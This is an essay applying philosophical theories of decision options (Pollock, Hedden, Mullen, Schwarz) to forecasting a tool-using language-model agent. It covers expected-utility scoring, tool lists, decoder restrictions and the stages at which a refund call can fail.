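Pollock finds no infallible action, so he keeps ordinary actions as the options and changes how to score them. He calls the usual weighted average "expected value", or EV, and uses "expected utility" only for his new measure, which he reaches by correcting a series of simpler proposals.

The simplest method is to multiply the value of an action by the chance of succeeding at it. This omits what happens when the attempt fails. Someone who tries to lever up a boulder may pull a muscle whether or not the boulder moves. If the refund agent has a credence of 0.1 that its call will succeed, this method gives 0.1 · 10 = 1 and leaves out the value of 4 that the agent gets from a failed call.

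Using the expected value of *trying* to do A corrects this, since it covers both success and failure. But it leaves out the chance that the agent never gets to try. In a war game, a player may plan an attack with an airplane that the opponent might destroy first, and that risk should count against the plan.

Pollock shows that multiplying an action's value by the chance of being able to try it can reverse the correct ranking. Suppose you get $10 whatever you do. Doing A brings another $10, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that you will be able to try it, though you will certainly succeed if you do. Doing B brings another $1, and you can certainly do it. A is the better choice, since a 50 per cent chance of an extra $10 is worth more than a certain extra $1. But the multiplication reduces A's total value from $20 to $10, while B's stays at $11.

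The mistake is to discount the $10 that the agent gets in any case. Pollock therefore discounts only the value that the attempt adds over performing none of the alternatives, which he writes as *nil*. A then scores 0.5 · (20 − 10) = 5 and B scores 1 · (11 − 10) = 1.

There is one more correction. Imagine that you have no money and a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 bill in a lottery, and that you are considering the pointless action of turning the bill around in your hand. You can try this only if you have won, so the expected value of trying is $20, while the expected value of doing nothing is almost zero. Turning the bill seems to add $20, when all of that comes from the lottery. Pollock avoids this by comparing the attempt with doing nothing *given that you are able to try*. That is also worth $20, so turning the bill adds nothing. The complete measure is

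expected-utility(A) = P(can try A) · [EV(try A) − EV(nil | can try A)]

If there is no chance of being able to try A, Pollock sets its score at zero.

The formula looks as if it had been assembled to fit the examples, as Pollock acknowledges, but he proves that it ranks actions in the same way as the expected values of policies of the form "try A if you can, and otherwise do nothing". The value of such a policy is

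P(can try A) · EV(try A) + P(can't try A) · EV(nil | can't try A)

We can divide the value of doing nothing in the same way:

P(can try A) · EV(nil | can try A) + P(can't try A) · EV(nil | can't try A)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the cases in which the agent can't try and leaves Pollock's measure. The value of doing nothing is the same for every action we score, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking. The table shows each method applied to his example.

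| Method | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of trying, times the chance of being able to try | 10 | 11 | B |
| Pollock's measure | 5 | 1 | A |
| Value of the policy "try it if you can" | 15 | 11 | A |

Software agents face this kind of risk whenever they plan a call that they can't make yet. Suppose the refund agent has to wait for the customer to confirm some details, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the harness will end the conversation first. That would leave the customer with nothing, an outcome worth 2. If the agent gets to make the call, it is worth 9.7, as before. The policy of calling the tool if it can is worth 0.5 · 9.7 + 0.5 · 2 = 5.85, slightly less than escalating now, which is worth 6. A model that included only the chance of the call failing would predict that the agent would wait.

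Mullen objects that these policies can assign a risk to the wrong action. He imagines a hiker who can ford a creek or go home, and who thinks a demon might strike her down just as she is about to decide on either. The policy "go home if you can, otherwise do nothing" includes every case in which she does nothing because she can't go home. In some of those cases, the demon struck her down as she was about to decide to ford the creek, so the danger of choosing to ford lowers the score of going home. This defect is real, but it arises only when moving towards an action can trigger the event that blocks it, as when a harness shuts an agent down for beginning to write a forbidden command. It doesn't arise when a conversation may time out whatever the agent intends.

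### Decisions as options

Hedden again treats options as decisions, and sees an advantage in what Pollock saw as a flaw. An agent's options are propositions of the form "she decides now to do A", each of which she is able to make true. They are mutually exclusive and include every decision open to her. To keep the decisions separate, he reads each one as deciding *only* to do A, so deciding to cook is a different option from deciding to cook and clean.

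This requires some view of which decisions a person can make. Hedden doesn't commit to one, but he discusses the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that you can decide to do anything unless you believe the decision would be ineffective. A puzzle by Gregory Kavka supports this view. Someone offers you a large sum for deciding now to drink a toxin an hour from now. The toxin would make you briefly ill, and you keep the money even if you don't drink it. You seem unable to make that decision, because you know you would change your mind later.

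Hedden claims that his account has the advantage of counting the bad effects of deciding itself. Suppose you would rather stay home than go to church, but believe that God punishes people who decide to skip church and spares those who forget or oversleep. For illustration, let a morning at home be worth 5 and a morning at church 3, and let God's punishment subtract 20. If you think there is only a 0.05 chance that your staying home would result from a decision, then staying home is worth 5 − 0.05 · 20 = 4, which is more than going to church. This value is high because it includes cases of oversleeping, which you can't choose. *Deciding* to stay home is worth only 5 − 20 = −15, so Hedden concludes that you should decide to go to church.

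Hedden's position seems stronger than Pollock's for predicting what an agent will do. If Pollock can't run for Congress without making a decision that will anger his wife, we should expect that to influence him. The chance that he never gets to the grocery store may also influence whether he decides to go, particularly if deciding to go means giving up something else. Pollock's examples are more persuasive as a warning that the value of deciding to do something can differ from the value of doing it.

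The other gain concerns *Chisholm's paradox*, in which doubts about your own self-control seem to give you conflicting obligations. In Hedden's version, adapted from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is invited to write an article for a prestigious volume. Accepting and writing would be best, and accepting without writing would be worst, because it would annoy the editors. He can write the article, but believes that if he accepts, he will put it off forever. So it seems that he ought to decline, and also that he ought to accept and write. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, someone who ought to accept and write ought to accept, which contradicts the claim that he ought to decline.

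Suppose accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing is worth 0, and he gives himself a 0.1 chance of writing if he accepts. If his options are to accept or decline, accepting has an expected value of 0.1 · 10 = 1, so he should decline. If his options are to accept and write, to accept and not write, or to decline, he should accept and write, which is worth 10. The two answers conflict because combining accepting and writing into one option leaves out his doubt about whether he will write, just as the option "refund the purchase" left out the agent's doubts about the tool.

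On Hedden's account, Procrastinate's only options are the decisions he can make now. On Bratman's view, he can't decide to accept and write, since he believes the decision would be ineffective. Even if he could, that decision would be worth no more than deciding to accept, because he would still expect not to write. Either way, he should decide to decline. Hedden denies that this lets Procrastinate off too easily, since we can still criticise him for being weak-willed, or for believing without good evidence that he is.

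An AI agent working through a long task may be unable to settle now what it will do twenty steps later. If it expects to stop after fixing a bug, the option "fix the bug and document the change" shouldn't receive the full value of doing both.

### Being certain of one's decisions

Mullen counts as options only the decisions that an agent is certain she can make, and uses the example of the jamming lever to justify this requirement. Schwarz attributes a similar requirement of certainty to Jeffrey and Jordan Howard Sobel.

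One of his arguments for treating decisions, rather than outward actions, as options shows that an option's description can include good news even when no failure is likely. Harry must pull a lever twice, choosing lever *a* or lever *b* each time. Pulling *b* first disables *a*, so he must then pull *b* again, and he wins and loses nothing. If he pulls *a* first, he will learn which of two equally likely situations he is in. In the good one, pulling *a* again wins $100 and pulling *b* wins nothing. In the bad one, pulling *a* again loses $240 and pulling *b* loses $230.

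Harry should pull *b* twice. He expects to lose $65 if he starts with *a* and then does whatever is best, and $70 if he commits to pulling *a* twice. But suppose he is sure that, if he pulls *a* first, he will leave the second pull open. He would then pull *a* again only after learning that the situation is good. Given that he pulls *a* twice, he is certain to win $100, so the formula ranks pulling *a* twice highest. Mullen avoids this by scoring the decision to pull *a* twice, which Harry would make before he knew the situation. The same mistake could occur with a coding agent that releases a patch only if it passes the tests. "Test the patch and release it" would look perfectly safe, because the agent never releases a patch that fails.

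Mullen answers the objection that agents rarely have such certainty by arguing that doubts which affect every option equally do no harm. Suppose there is a chance q that a heart attack will prevent whatever an agent chooses, and that this outcome has utility h. Each option's score then changes from EU to (1 − q) · EU + q · h, which leaves the ranking unchanged. For the refund agent, a general outage of the harness would be a shared risk, while a revoked credential affects only one option. Under a softmax rule, however, even a shared risk moves the predicted probabilities closer together, because it multiplies the differences between scores by 1 − q.

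A doubt about one particular decision is harder to deal with. Mullen's hiker Brenda is certain that she can go home, but thinks a demon might strike her down just as she is about to decide to ford a creek. If continuing her hike is worth 10, going home 0 and being struck down −50, then deciding to ford the creek scores 10, because the demon hasn't stopped her if she has made the decision. This repeats the original error, since the score assumes that she succeeds in deciding and so leaves out the chance that she is struck down first.

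Mullen's solution is to make the option a conditional statement: if Brenda were able to decide to ford the creek, she would. This is true both when she fords the creek and when the demon strikes her down just as she is about to decide to, so both outcomes count towards the option's score. The option is worth less than going home if she thinks being struck down is more than one fifth as likely as fording the creek. This gives sensible results, but the option is no longer anything like an action. Because an agent may be unable to carry out her best option, Mullen also revises the instruction so that she ought to do as much of it as she can, such as trying to pull the best lever when she can only try.

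His account has a drawback, as he points out. Suppose Harry decides to open a box containing £5,000, gets distracted, and opens one containing £1,000. We would normally say he didn't do what he ought to have done, but if his options are decisions, he did. This matters less for prediction, as long as the forecaster doesn't assume Harry will open the box he decided on.

### A rule for the modeller

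When the chance of failure could change how the options rank, the model should include it in the option's outcomes, and the option's description shouldn't rule it out. A modeller can check this by asking whether the agent could do what the description says and still get the unwanted result. *What are our options? (again)* gives the example of Bob, who suspects, correctly, that the button in front of him is a light switch. "Press the button" passes the check, but "turn on the light by pressing the button" fails because it excludes the possibility that the button does something else.

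Pollock's search suggests that no description of an action will exclude every failure. A modeller can stop refining the description once the remaining risks are too small to matter or affect all the options equally. For the refund agent, "call the refund tool" is usually cautious enough. If something might prevent the agent from making the call, the modeller should score the policy "call the refund tool if possible" and include what happens if it isn't possible.

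## Treating the agent's outputs as its options

"Call the refund tool" is a safer description of an option than "refund the purchase" because it doesn't assume the payment system will issue the refund. Philosophers have looked for a rule that picks out the right description in every case. The description must leave out any fact the agent is unsure about but still be detailed enough to distinguish one option from another. Doing both is hard for human agents. Schwarz proposes starting from whatever the agent's decision process directly produces, which for a language model is its output.

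### Lewis and the light switch

Lewis's definition, from 1981, requires options to be the most detailed propositions that the agent can make true at will, and to form a partition. *What are our options? (again)* tests it on Bob and the button that he correctly suspects is a light switch. There are four possibilities:

| | The button is a light switch | The button is something else |
|---|---|---|
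| Bob presses it | A1 | A2 |
| Bob doesn't press it | A3 | A4 |

Bob's options ought to be the two rows, pressing and not pressing. But Lewis defines options as the most detailed propositions that Bob can make true, and because the button is a light switch, Bob can make A1 true by pressing it and A3 true by leaving it alone. If A1 and A3 are options, other options must cover A2 and A4 to complete the partition. Bob can't make either true, since he can't turn a light switch into something else. So no set of propositions fits the definition.

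The same trouble arises with any fact outside the agent's control. In an earlier post, *What are our options?*, Schwarz points out that someone who can raise her hand can also make it true that she raises her hand and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon. Treating this as one of her options is harmless if she is certain that he did. But if she is unsure, and raising her hand on a quiz show is a bet that he crossed, an option that includes the crossing will look like a winning bet.

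The earlier post proposes that no option should entail a fact that the agent can't control and isn't certain of. This excludes A1, but taken literally it also excludes pressing the button, because "Bob presses the button" entails "Bob presses the button or it is a light switch", which Bob can't make false and isn't certain of. Schwarz later gave up a similar repair because it seemed to allow Bob the strange option of pressing the button if and only if it is a light switch.

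### The blueberry and the marksman

*Objects of Choice* begins with the sense of "can" that matters for decisions. If you fall out of a helicopter, you will hit the ground whatever you want or believe. If you come to a junction on a hike, whether you turn left or right depends on your beliefs and desires, which lead to a decision. Schwarz calls a decision available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. An agent can do whatever an available decision would bring about. He then proposes several conditions on options, including these:

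- *Ability*: a proposition is an option only if the agent can make it true, much as in Hedden's ability constraint.
- *Cover*: for anything the agent can make true, there is an option that would make it true if chosen.
- *Maximality*: a proposition is an option only if no other option entails it.
- *Deliberational Certainty*: a proposition is an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it just by making a decision.

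Cover requires a hiker's options at a junction to include both going left and going right. Maximality removes "raise a hand" when raising the left hand and raising the right hand are already options.

Deliberational Certainty matters when you are uncertain of the facts. Suppose you find a shrub whose berries might be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries, and you wonder whether to eat one. They are in fact blueberries, so you can eat a blueberry. But if "eat a blueberry" were your option, the calculation would leave out the risk of poisoning. Deciding to eat a berry can't make you certain that it is a blueberry, so the condition excludes "eat a blueberry" but allows "eat a berry from this shrub".

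Requiring certainty that you *can* do something wouldn't be enough. If you know that one of two berries is a blueberry and the other is a tutsan berry, you may be certain that you can eat the blueberry, because one of your choices would do it, even though you don't know which one.

Although descriptions must leave some things out, as the berries show, an example from Jeffrey shows how much they must include. An experienced marksman aims at a distant target, adjusting his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. He is in effect choosing among thousands of ways of setting his joints. Cover requires a different option for each of them, and Deliberational Certainty requires that he could become certain of any of these options by choosing it. The description "I aim at the target" doesn't distinguish between postures. A list of the forces in his joints would, but he doesn't know what those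 forces are.

Schwarz argues that the marksman has voluntary control over the direction of his rifle, and that his goals and information explain why he points it where he does. Schwarz therefore rejects the view that the marksman only chooses to aim and some unconscious process does the rest. Even in simple choices, almost any proposition about what you are doing could turn out to be false, and Schwarz doubts that it would be rational to bet your life on one.

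### Why decisions and gambles don't solve the problem

If options are decisions, as Hedden proposes, the marksman still needs thousands of them. Deciding to shoot at the target is too vague, and he doesn't think in terms of setting his joints in one exact way. Schwarz imagines offering him a prize for deciding on one particular combination of forces. If that decision were among his options, under that description, he would be irrational not to win the prize. But failing to win it wouldn't be irrational, since he can't tell which way of aiming would win. People can also be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to decide it.

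Jeffrey took another approach, which grew out of his work on perception. A glance at a cloudy sky changes your probabilities without making you certain that it is cloudy. Jeffrey suggested that choices work the same way. When you choose, you assign probabilities to the things that might happen, and the option is that assignment, a kind of gamble.

Schwarz examines this idea with a robot whose decision module sends commands to its motors. The command for moving left normally moves it left, but a slippery floor or a glass wall may interfere. The robot gives such interference a probability of 0.2, so its option is to move left with probability 0.8 and stay in place with probability 0.2. If it learns that the floor is more likely to be slippery, the same command might amount to a gamble with a probability of 0.5 for each result.

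Jeffrey's account doesn't explain how the robot could work out these numbers. A programmer could install a formula:

P(move left) = Cr(no wall and not slippery) + 0.5 · Cr(no wall and slippery)

Here Cr is the robot's credence. If the robot is certain there is no wall and has credence 0.4 that the floor is slippery, the formula gives 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.8. If it becomes certain that the floor is slippery, the result is 0.5. But the programmer has permanently fixed the effect of a slippery floor. A robot with new wheels that grip better would need to revise that effect, and for this it must be able to track what happened each time it sent that command.

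### Schwarz's labels

Schwarz's solution is to give the robot a way of representing the command itself, separately from any belief about what the command does. It works as follows:

1. The agent has a set of *control states*, internal states that direct its behaviour. For the robot, these are motor commands.
2. Each control state X has its own element X* in the agent's probability space. X* is a bare label, which describes neither the electrical signal nor the movement.
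3. The agent has probabilities for what will happen given X*, such as 0.8 for moving left, and uses them to calculate the expected utility of X*.
4. When the agent chooses X*, it becomes certain of X*, and a reliable mechanism brings about X.
5. The agent observes what happens and adjusts the probabilities it attaches to X*.

If L is the command for moving left, the robot can learn that L* usually leads to leftward movement, but less often on a slippery floor. Schwarz notes that AI researchers already represent options in roughly this way, with a "transition model" that gives the probability of each new state of the world after each command.

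The labels meet both requirements for an option's description. L* includes no claim about the floor, so it can't obscure the risk of slipping. The labels are also mutually exclusive, however many there are, and even the marksman's thousands of postures can each have one. When he chooses, he becomes certain of a label but not of any fact about his joints or the target.

The drawback is that X* isn't a way the world might be, and Schwarz accepts that some readers won't want to call it a proposition. In *Newly published*, he describes the labels as an extra dimension in the space over which credences are defined, and suggests that perception needs an extra dimension too. He also has to set aside cases where something prevents the agent from bringing about a control state it has a label for.

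### From motor commands to tool calls

Schwarz's paper is about agents in general and doesn't discuss language models, so applying it to them is an inference, though a natural one. The output replaces the motor command, and the harness and payment system replace the floor. The refund agent's option is to emit a particular call, and whether the customer gets any money is a fact about the world. The agent's credence of 0.95 is its probability of a refund given that output. An error message lowers this probability for the rest of the conversation, just as the robot would learn about the floor by slipping.

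The account fits software better than people in one respect, because a software agent's outputs are easier to describe. The control state behind a marksman's shot is hard to write down, but the text of a tool call describes the call exactly, without implying anything about what the payment system will do. The harness normally keeps that text in the conversation, so the language model can read at the next step what it did at the last one. A modeller can therefore use the text as the option's label.

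The analogy is weaker for how the agent arrives at an output. In Schwarz's model, choosing X* reliably produces X. A language model produces probabilities for the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and a sampling procedure usually draws one at random. The same beliefs and desires can therefore lead to a refund call in one run and an escalation in the next. Schwarz mentions that such randomness could cause trouble for his definition of what an agent can do. A forecaster can account for it by using a choice rule, such as softmax, that assigns probabilities to outputs instead of predicting a single one.

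A language model also has no separate decision module like the robot's. The closest thing researchers have found is a vector that affects whether the model calls a tool or replies in words. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) built pairs of coding requests that differed only in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which the first verb led to a tool call and the second to a reply. They calculated the vector from the difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of request. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, adding the vector at one layer produced a tool call on every held-out "discuss"-type request, and subtracting it stopped every call on the held-out "write"-type requests. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, adding it turned 70 per cent of text replies into calls, while subtracting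 it stopped 36.7 per cent of calls.

This is good evidence for a compact internal state that controls behaviour, which is all Schwarz means by a decision. He doesn't require it to be conscious or to have its own module. But the vector covers only whether to call a tool, not which tool to call or what to write in the call, and the experiment doesn't show that the language model compares expected utilities. Gong and colleagues also found that the probability of a call depends heavily on the instructions for formatting one. With those instructions alone, it was close to 1 even when the request was for discussion. Without them, it was below one in a million, even though the tool's definition was still in the prompt.

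The moment of choice is harder to identify in models that reason in writing before they act. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of two such models. The probes predicted whether the model would call a tool before it wrote the first word of its reasoning, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activity towards the opposite choice changed 11 to 79 per cent of decisions at the strongest settings. In one case, a model that had only a volume control was told to play a song. Normally it explained that it couldn't, but after the push it set the volume to 100.

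These changes don't prove that the early state determines the decision, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept applying the push while the model was reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a contrary result for a model deciding whether to intervene. Before the model began to reason, its internal activity revealed little about the decision beyond what the input text did. With reasoning switched off, a probe at the same point scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 for predictions from the text alone. So when a model decides probably varies with the model and the task. A forecaster who defines the options as outputs doesn't have to know when the model decides, since the reasoning can count as part of the process that selects the output.

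### Which outputs the agent can produce

Some systems restrict what a language model may write by setting the probability of certain tokens to zero, so that the *decoder*, the part of the software that turns probabilities into text, never emits them. A call the decoder forbids is therefore outside the option set, whereas a finished call that the harness refuses stays in it, because the refused call is still an output, though one with a bad result.

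A ban in the decoder can also change the relative probabilities of the remaining outputs. Suppose the refund agent calls the refund tool with probability 0.8, calls the escalation tool with probability 0.1 and writes to the customer with probability 0.1. If we delete the refund call and rescale the other two, each has probability 0.5. But the language model writes one token at a time, and it begins a tool call with probability 0.9 before it writes the tool's name. If the decoder forbids the refund tool's name at that point, only the escalation tool's name is left, so the agent escalates with probability 0.9 and writes to the customer with probability 0.1.

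Among the outputs that the decoder allows, the closest match to Schwarz's definition is to say that the agent "can" produce an output if some change to the information and goals it receives could lead it to do so, with the language model, the decoder and the harness held fixed. The refund agent can therefore emit the database call that grants store credit, because a message describing the tool could lead it to do so. Counting every output that has any chance of occurring would be too permissive. Ordinary sampling gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so the agent could produce almost anything, including a password it has never seen. Counting outputs that the model could produce if it were trained differently would be just as permissive.

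This leaves some borderline cases. A message could also supply the password, so the agent "can" enter it in the sense that you can open a safe whose combination you don't know. Schwarz similarly asks whether wanting to touch a spider is a possible variation of your desires if you are terrified of spiders. Developers train language models to refuse some requests, and it is equally unclear whether an agent that always refuses to write a command can write it. Someone assessing risk should probably say that it can, unless there is strong evidence that no message would change its behaviour.

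A more familiar approach is the *conditional analysis*, on which an agent can do something if it would do it on trying or deciding to. Schwarz avoids this analysis, partly because of well-known objections and partly because he doesn't want to define a decision by what it is a decision to do. Jacob Rosenthal's *Conditional analyses of options for action* (2023) argues that several of the objections don't apply to options and that modified versions of the analysis can deal with others. The conditional analysis suggests testing an AI agent by telling it to emit the call, but a refusal wouldn't show whether the agent was unable or unwilling.

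### Tokens, calls or plans

An output can be as short as one token, and a single call may contain dozens of tokens, so researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning have to decide which unit counts as an action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the smallest unit, a single token. At each step the model picks one of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the only immediate effect is to add that token to the text.

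Treating tokens as options is consistent, but it makes forecasting difficult. The first token of a refund call does nothing for the customer, so its value depends entirely on how the agent expects to finish the call. The forecaster would have to evaluate every continuation, and even with the smaller vocabulary there are about 10^135 strings of 30 tokens. Single tokens are useful as options only when one token settles something important, as in the experiments by Gong and colleagues, where the first token showed whether the model was calling a tool.

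For agents that use tools, researchers often choose a unit larger than a single token. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, models reasoning as a series of single tokens but treats an agent's complete response at each turn as one action. One reason, given in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that the environment executes a command only when the command is complete. *Turn-PPO* (2025) adds that the text grows one token at a time within a response, but then a whole block, such as a tool's result, arrives from outside. A token-level model has to treat these very different changes as the same kind of step, which makes it harder to estimate how good each situation is for the agent.

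*SeeUPO* (2026) likewise finds the complete response a more natural unit for multi-turn conversations. These works are about training, where the difficulty is deciding which parts of a long attempt deserve credit for its success. They don't test which unit best predicts an agent's choices. But a call affects the outside world only once it is complete, and that matters just as much for forecasting.

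A decision model with calls as its options can still include information about tokens. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes the probability of a complete output as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. In the decoder example, the probability of beginning a tool call was 0.9 and the probability of then naming the refund tool was 8/9, so the refund call had a probability of 0.8.

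Plans are usually too large to be options. The refund agent might intend to call the refund tool and escalate if the call fails, but its first output contains only the refund call. If the call fails, the agent chooses again and may not escalate. The forecaster should therefore treat the call as the option and value it partly by what the agent expects to choose later. A plan can be a single option if it fits into one output. This would happen if the agent could write a short program that requests the refund and escalates on an error, and the harness ran it to the end.

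Koon's account of human options supports a finer division. He builds options from *atomic movements*. Each atomic movement specifies exactly what the agent will do over a short interval with one of the smallest parts of her body or mind that she consciously controls, typically a single muscle or mental faculty. An option combines one atomic movement for every such part. Moving your hand forward six micrometres and moving it seven are different options only if your control is precise enough to choose between them. The agent has new options as soon as she can change any part of what she is doing.

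A complete output is like one of these combinations, with tokens in place of muscles. But if we apply Koon's rule about timing strictly, a language model gets new options after every token, since it could always continue differently. The case for treating whole calls as options rests on when the agent's behaviour first affects the world and when the agent can learn the result, which his rule doesn't cover.

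His reason for making options exclude one another also applies here. If doing one thing is the worst option and doing it together with something else is the best, the agent ought both to do it and not to do it. Some harnesses accept several tool calls in one output. For these, "call the refund tool" should mean calling only that tool, and calling it while also escalating should be a separate option.

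### When to merge outputs

Koon concedes that his theory produces a huge number of options. For example, walking to Damascus left foot first and walking there right foot first are different options. He suspects that any sufficiently detailed theory will do the same, but a forecaster can't work with such a long list. Schwarz is more willing to use ordinary descriptions in practice, so the many ways of picking a berry can count as one option if it makes little difference to you exactly how you pick it.

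This suggests that a modeller can merge two outputs if the agent expects them to lead to the same results with the same probabilities, and values those results equally. Equal expected utility alone is not enough. Koon points out that you could save five dogs by volunteering at the pound or by working overtime and donating the money, and these are clearly different actions. Similarly, an agent might value store credit exactly as much as escalation, but the customer would notice the difference, and bad news about the database would make only one of them less attractive to the agent.

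A modeler can merge two outputs into one option only if they have the same results, including later in the conversation. *Stratagem* (2026) and *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) both divide a response into reasoning and a part that acts on the environment. Two responses with different reasoning but the same refund call have the same immediate effect. The modeler can merge them if the harness deletes the reasoning afterwards, but if the reasoning stays in the conversation, it may influence what the agent does after an error.

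Failing to merge equivalent outputs can distort a softmax prediction. When the credence that the tool works is one third, calling it and escalating are both worth 6, so each has a probability of 0.5. If the refund call has a comments field, and the modeller counts ten harmless wordings as ten options but escalation as only one, the probability of a refund call rises to 10/11, or about 0.91, although nothing about the agent has changed.

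Merging too much can change the prediction as well. Suppose the shop has just updated the refund tool. The agent thinks that a call quoting the payment reference has a 0.5 chance of working, and that a call quoting the old order number has a 0.1 chance. With 10 for a refund and 4 for a failed call, as before, the values are:

EU(call with payment reference) = 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 4 = 7

EU(call with order number) = 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · 4 = 4.6

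Escalation is worth 6, so an agent that picks the best option will make the call with the payment reference. But suppose the modeller merges the two calls into "call the refund tool" and assumes, from the agent's earlier conversations, that it uses each form half the time. The merged option is then worth 0.5 · 7 + 0.5 · 4.6 = 5.8, and the model wrongly predicts escalation. The modeller could avoid the mistake by assuming that the agent will use the better form, but that requires evaluating the two forms separately.

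The test uses the agent's expectations, which may be wrong. The agent might regard two date formats as interchangeable when the payment system accepts only one. A forecaster can count them as a single option when predicting whether the agent will call the tool, but to predict whether the customer will get a refund, the forecaster also needs to know how often the agent uses each format.

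## Working out which actions are listed and which are available

Suppose a modeller treats tool calls as the refund agent's options. To decide which calls belong in the option set at a given moment, the modeller needs to know which actions are listed in the agent's instructions and tool definitions, and which are available, meaning the agent could actually bring them about at that moment. The modeller can find the listed actions by reading, but has to trace each call from the language model's output to its effect on the world to find the available ones.

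### Reading the tool list

The best place to find the listed actions is the complete request that the harness sends to the language model, because a developer's configuration files may not match it. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the company's software inserts tool definitions into the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The modeller should read the whole message, not just the definitions, because an instruction such as "Offer a replacement if the item is in stock" lists an action even if no tool has that name.

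A prohibition also names an action. If the refund agent's instructions said "never use the database to grant store credit", granting store credit would become a listed action. It would also stay available, because the instruction wouldn't stop the harness from accepting the call. The inventory should therefore include the action and note that it is prohibited.

A tool's description is evidence that the tool is listed, but not that it works, because the description can be wrong. Many harnesses get their tools from separate programs, called tool servers, through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting software to language models. Servers can attach notes on how a tool behaves, but Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires harnesses to treat these notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

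### Lists that change during a run

When a harness requests a tool server's list of tools, the server returns each tool's name, description and inputs. The Model Context Protocol lets a server change this list over time and leave out tools that the harness has no permission to use. Before July 2026, the list could also differ from one connection to the next. The latest revision of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026) ended that, so a tester who presents the deployed agent's permissions should get the same list as the deployed agent.

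However, harnesses don't always have the current list. A harness may keep a copy for as long as the server suggests, which is five minutes in the specification's example. Servers can send a notice when the list changes, but only to harnesses that have subscribed, and some harnesses ignore it. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a user describes servers that offer only a login tool until the user logs in, then add more tools. If the harness ignores the notice, the new tools don't appear until the user restarts the session. Until then, they exist on the server but aren't listed for the agent, because their definitions haven't reached the language model.

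Developers also hold definitions back on purpose. In one example from Anthropic, the definitions of 58 tools from five servers take up about 55,000 tokens before a conversation starts. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude gets significantly worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. With tool search on, the language model starts with a search tool and a few definitions the developer has chosen to load. When it searches, the software finds the three to five closest matches and adds their definitions to the conversation.

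OpenAI's version hides less from the language model. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model still gets the name and description of a tool that the developer holds back individually, and lacks mainly the details of its inputs. If the developer has put several tools into a group, the model gets only the group's name and description. A refund tool held back individually would therefore be listed under OpenAI's system but not under Anthropic's. If the tool were in a group called "billing", OpenAI's system would not list it. When a tool is not listed, the search is listed instead, and it resembles the "explore" action that Halpern, Rong and Saxena added to the Markov decision process. The modeller can keep a separate column for tools that a search might find.

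Every entry needs a note of the step in the conversation it applies to. OpenAI lets developers add tools partway through a conversation and remove tools that a search has loaded. It also lets a language model write a program that calls tools, but *Programmatic Tool Calling* says the program can't search for tools once it is running. If the refund agent wrote a program to request the refund and escalate if there was an error, the agent would have to load both tools before running the program.

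Software can decide automatically whether to load tools at the start or hold them back. Anthropic documents a setting that loads tool definitions at the start if they fit within 10 per cent of the text the language model can take in, and holds them back otherwise. On hosting platforms that don't support tool search, the software loads everything at the start. The same configuration can therefore produce different lists in different deployments.

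### Calls the language model cannot write

Some settings keep a tool on the list but make it unavailable to the language model. OpenAI's guide describes one that limits calls to a chosen subset of the tools and leaves the full list in the conversation. This saves money because the software can reuse its earlier processing of that list.

Other settings remove the option to reply in plain text. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API* has a mode in which the language model can only call functions, and a developer can limit which ones. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains how to guarantee that the language model calls a tool and that the inputs match the tool's definition. With such a setting, the refund agent couldn't ask the customer a question or apologise at that step unless it had a tool for sending messages.

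Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a strict mode for tool calls, in which the decoder allows only tokens that fit the tool's definition, so a number of passengers is written as 2, never as "two". The tool's name is also always one that the developer or Anthropic has supplied. The refund agent's harness accepts calls to a database tool that isn't in the tool definitions. If the developer turned on strict mode for all the agent's tools, the language model could no longer write a call to the database tool, and store credit would no longer be in the available set.

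Strict mode has gaps, though. Anthropic builds the rules for permitted calls from the full set of tools, including those it holds back until the model searches for them. The decoder can therefore permit a call to a tool whose definition isn't in the conversation, and only a test would show whether the harness carries it out. Anthropic's tools for operating a computer or a browser don't accept strict mode.

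### From output to effect

After the language model writes a call, the call can still fail at several later stages. Any of these stages can make a listed action unavailable, even if the action's definition has not changed.

| Stage | What can go wrong | How a refund call might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Name and inputs | The software doesn't recognise the tool, or an input has the wrong form | The agent writes the date of purchase in the wrong format |
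| Permission | A rule or a person refuses the call | A manager has to confirm large refunds and says no |
| Credentials | The digital key is missing, out of date or too limited | The key allows the agent to view payments but not to return them |
| Outside service | The service is down, or its own rules forbid the action | The return period has ended |

The error message often shows the stage at which a call failed. The Model Context Protocol separates errors in the request, such as an unknown tool, from errors in carrying it out, such as a date in the wrong format. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) assigns code 401 to a missing or invalid key and 403 to a valid key that doesn't cover the operation.

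These codes concern the harness's access to the tool server. A tool server must not accept or pass on keys meant for other services, so a server that offers a refund tool needs its own key for the payment system. If the refund agent's tools work this way, the company revoked this key. The harness still has permission to use the tool server, so the server still lists the refund tool, and an auditor who checked only the harness's permissions would find nothing wrong.

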